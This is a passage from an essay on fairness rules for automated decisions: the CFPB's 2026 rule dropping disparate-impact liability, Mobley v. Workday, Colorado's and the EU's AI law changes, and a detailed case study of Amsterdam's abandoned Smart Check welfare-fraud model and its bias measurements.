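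The CFPB also argues that liability for outcomes may lead lenders to consider protected attributes when they design their policies, which the Act was meant to prevent. This worry is reasonable if a lender responds by deciding cases according to group, but much weaker if the lender tests its results, finds a gap and buys rent records, because it then judges everyone by the same records. Opponents of the rule noted that the CFPB had given no examples of lenders responding as it feared.

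One industry group argued that lenders already have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy borrowers. That incentive would lead the lender to buy the rent records, but it gives no reason to prefer the less discriminatory of two equally profitable models.

The rule also restricts what lenders may do voluntarily. The Act lets companies run special purpose credit programmes for people who would otherwise be unlikely to get credit, or would get it only on worse terms. For-profit lenders could previously reserve these programmes for people who shared a protected attribute, but *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB's online summary, confirms that they can no longer do so by race, colour, national origin or sex. A for-profit lender therefore has no duty under the credit law to justify its approval gap, and has lost one direct way of closing it. A separate rule of 1 May 2026 makes gaps in small-business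 lending harder for outsiders to study, because lenders no longer have to report prices, reasons for refusal or detailed racial and ethnic categories.

The change to the effects test came into force on 21 July 2026. Mortgage lenders are still liable for disparate impact under housing law, and some states hold other lenders liable too, so the same model may be lawful for one loan and open to challenge for another. Four organisations, including the National Fair Housing Alliance, have sued to overturn the rule. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that they didn't ask the court to suspend the rule, and that both sides have until 12 January 2027 to submit their arguments.

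### Liability without intent in *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley is a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use screening tools made by Workday, a business software company, and got no offers. He sued Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate-impact claims to continue, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025).

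Rejected applicants can rarely find out what a model considered, and they may have no evidence that anyone wanted to exclude them. In a disparate-impact case they can rely on the pattern of results. Mobley could win even if Workday's software uses no protected attribute and nobody there knew of a disparity.

In May 2025 the court let Mobley notify other applicants that they could join a collective claim of age discrimination. The EEOC had supported him earlier in the case, citing guidance on hiring algorithms that it later deleted. He lost that support when the federal government retreated from the issue, but his case continued.

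The courts could still narrow the law the plaintiff relies on. In January 2026, according to HR Dive, Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law protects only employees, not job applicants, from disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts have held. The case has survived several attempts to dismiss it. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by the law firm Duane Morris, describes one that partly succeeded. The court ruled on a motion to dismiss in June 2026, but Duane Morris stresses that this was not a final ruling on the merits. The case has established that a software vendor may have to defend its results in court, but it has not established that Workday's tools discriminate.

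### Colorado and the European Union

In 2024 Colorado passed a law with a broad duty about outcomes, which would have required organisations that use high-risk AI systems to take reasonable steps to avoid "algorithmic discrimination". Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the law, arguing that the term was unconstitutionally vague, according to CFO Dive. On 14 May, before the law had taken effect, the governor signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

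The law that replaced Colorado's AI Act gives people rights to information, including explanations of decisions made with AI. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that developers and users of these systems can't shift responsibility for discrimination claims to each other by contract, so companies still have to take other discrimination laws into account.

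An explanation can help someone refused because of an error in their records. It helps a member of group B in district 2 less. The lender could truthfully tell them that people in their district default too often, and they would have no way of knowing that the lender had refused 80% of their group.

European lawmakers have instead made it easier to check for unequal outcomes. Data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health, so a developer may be unable to test whether a system disadvantages a minority. A new Article 4a of the EU's AI Act allows developers to process such data to detect and correct bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the main conditions for high-risk systems:

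- The processing must be strictly necessary.
- Other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, must not be good enough for the purpose.
- The developer must limit re-use of the data and keep it secure.
- The developer must delete it after correcting the bias.

The article also extends the permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI without developing it.

These conditions seem to suit testing and training better than making decisions. A developer could use ethnicity to find a bias, adjust the model's weights and then delete the data. But a lender that had to know each applicant's ethnicity to meet a minimum approval rate would need the data for as long as the minimum applied. The article also sets no approval rate or error rate that a system has to meet, so a developer still has to choose what counts as bias.

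The amendments to the EU AI Act were in force by 29 July 2026, but the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring and credit scoring, apply later. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that lawmakers moved the deadlines to 2027 and 2028. Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes* gives the dates in the provisional deal as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

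### Amsterdam chooses a measure in advance

Amsterdam committed itself to something more specific than these laws require. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and avoid bias. At the time, caseworkers chose which applications to investigate, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes without warning, and payments may be late during an investigation.

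Amsterdam had good reason to be careful after the benefits scandal that brought down the Dutch government. The city gave its code and documents to the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which investigated the project with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. They published their findings in 2025.

Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 facts about an applicant, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

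The city also chose a measure of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares four possible measures, using figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
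| Wrong flags as a share of applicants who didn't merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Amsterdam decided to equalise the share of applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. It reasoned on moral grounds that needless investigations harm people, so the burden should fall equally on every group. The city also considered equalising the share of flags that were wrong, but thought this had more to do with the model's efficiency than with its effect on vulnerable groups. On this second measure, Dutch applicants were at a disadvantage.

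Under the chosen measure, the model could have met the city's standard and still given a non-Dutch applicant with a faultless application reason to complain of unequal treatment. Judging by the figures, about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants didn't merit investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would have met the standard. But it would have flagged about 28% of the Dutch applicants who didn't merit investigation, and 37% of the non-Dutch ones.

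### Reweighting the data

The city tested the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff re-examine those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Although the model left out the protected attributes, it was, by the city's measure, about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes the *MIT Technology Review* article, adds that the model was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

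The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before automating a decision. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. For example, suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 merited investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 did. A developer can adjust the counts like this:

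| | Cases | Weight per case | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, merited investigation | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, did not | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, merited investigation | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, did not | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

In the weighted data, half of each group merited investigation, so using proxies for nationality does little to improve a model's predictions. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions. The city needed people's nationality to train and test the model, but the model didn't use nationality to score new applicants.

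In tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. It also seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But reweighting substantially increased the difference between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong. The city had corrected only the bias related to nationality and migration background. The model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people who didn't merit investigation, and reweighting widened that gap too.

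Amsterdam was confident enough to announce the project publicly. The city claimed in its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also promised that an employee would check every flag before an investigation began and that a person would make the final decision on benefits.

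### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through Smart Check, and this time the flags had consequences for applicants. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the register lists it as April to July.

The model was biased again, this time in the opposite direction. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also more likely to wrongly flag people with children, a bias the city hadn't checked for. It increased the number of investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation.

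The extra investigations probably occurred because the cut-off was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the cases in the training data merited investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off. Nobody has established why the bias reversed, so that the model now erred against the same groups as the caseworkers had.

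Some of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, or about 22% more women than men. A fair model would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. If both numbers were doubled, chance would produce such a gap only about 3% of the time. The pilot is therefore much better evidence that a model can pass a test on old data and still fail with new applicants than that the model has a lasting bias against women.

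The accounts also disagree about whether the city could compare the model with its caseworkers. According to the *MIT Technology Review* article, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the pilot can't show whether Smart Check was more or less biased than the caseworkers would have been that summer. One pilot of one model also can't establish that a fair version is impossible. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another 12 months to keep testing and improving the model.

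### A limit the city could fail

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the city council he had decided to stop the pilot. He later explained he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

The advance commitment made a difference because the team had already chosen how to measure bias and knew it would have to cancel the project if it couldn't correct the bias. Without a fixed measure, someone who wanted to save Smart Check could have searched for one that made the pilot look better. De Koning conceded that the city couldn't "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating.

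But keeping the commitment was easy by then. The city had projected savings of €2.4 million a year, which the model was unlikely to deliver because it led to more investigations and was no better at choosing which cases to investigate. We don't know whether Amsterdam would have stopped a biased model that saved money, which would have been a much harder test of an ethical constraint.

The commitment also covered only the software, not the whole welfare office, which is the kind of gap Narayanan's criticism of fairness metrics predicts. After the pilot, the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. If the goal was equal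 exposure to needless investigation, the city had as much reason to hold caseworkers to it as the software.

### The objection to being scored

Many of the people Smart Check would have scored opposed even a fairer version of it. In the autumn of 2021, the city presented its plan to its Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to use fewer variables and leave out age, but still opposed the plan. In March 2022, it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

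The city could reply that caseworkers already screened every application, and that a good model would have spared people needless investigations. The city was looking for honest mistakes as well as fraud, since people who are overpaid have to return the money and can end up in debt. These are fair points, but they depended on the model working, and the council's members were being asked to bear the risk that it wouldn't.

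De Koning doubted that anything would have persuaded the advisory council, because its members were so afraid of another scandal. Even so, the city had asked for the council's views but had not let it decide whether the project should go ahead. The elected city council learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. By then the city had chosen its measure of fairness and corrected the model, but elected politicians had never voted on whether to score welfare applicants at all.

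Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, agreed that the caseworkers' process was also discriminatory and said the council had always held that view. She and other advocates wanted the city to address the rising cost of living, the burden of documenting every change in a person's circumstances, and officials' distrust of the people they serve. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. That algorithm would also make mistakes, but a person flagged by mistake might only receive an unnecessary letter offering help.
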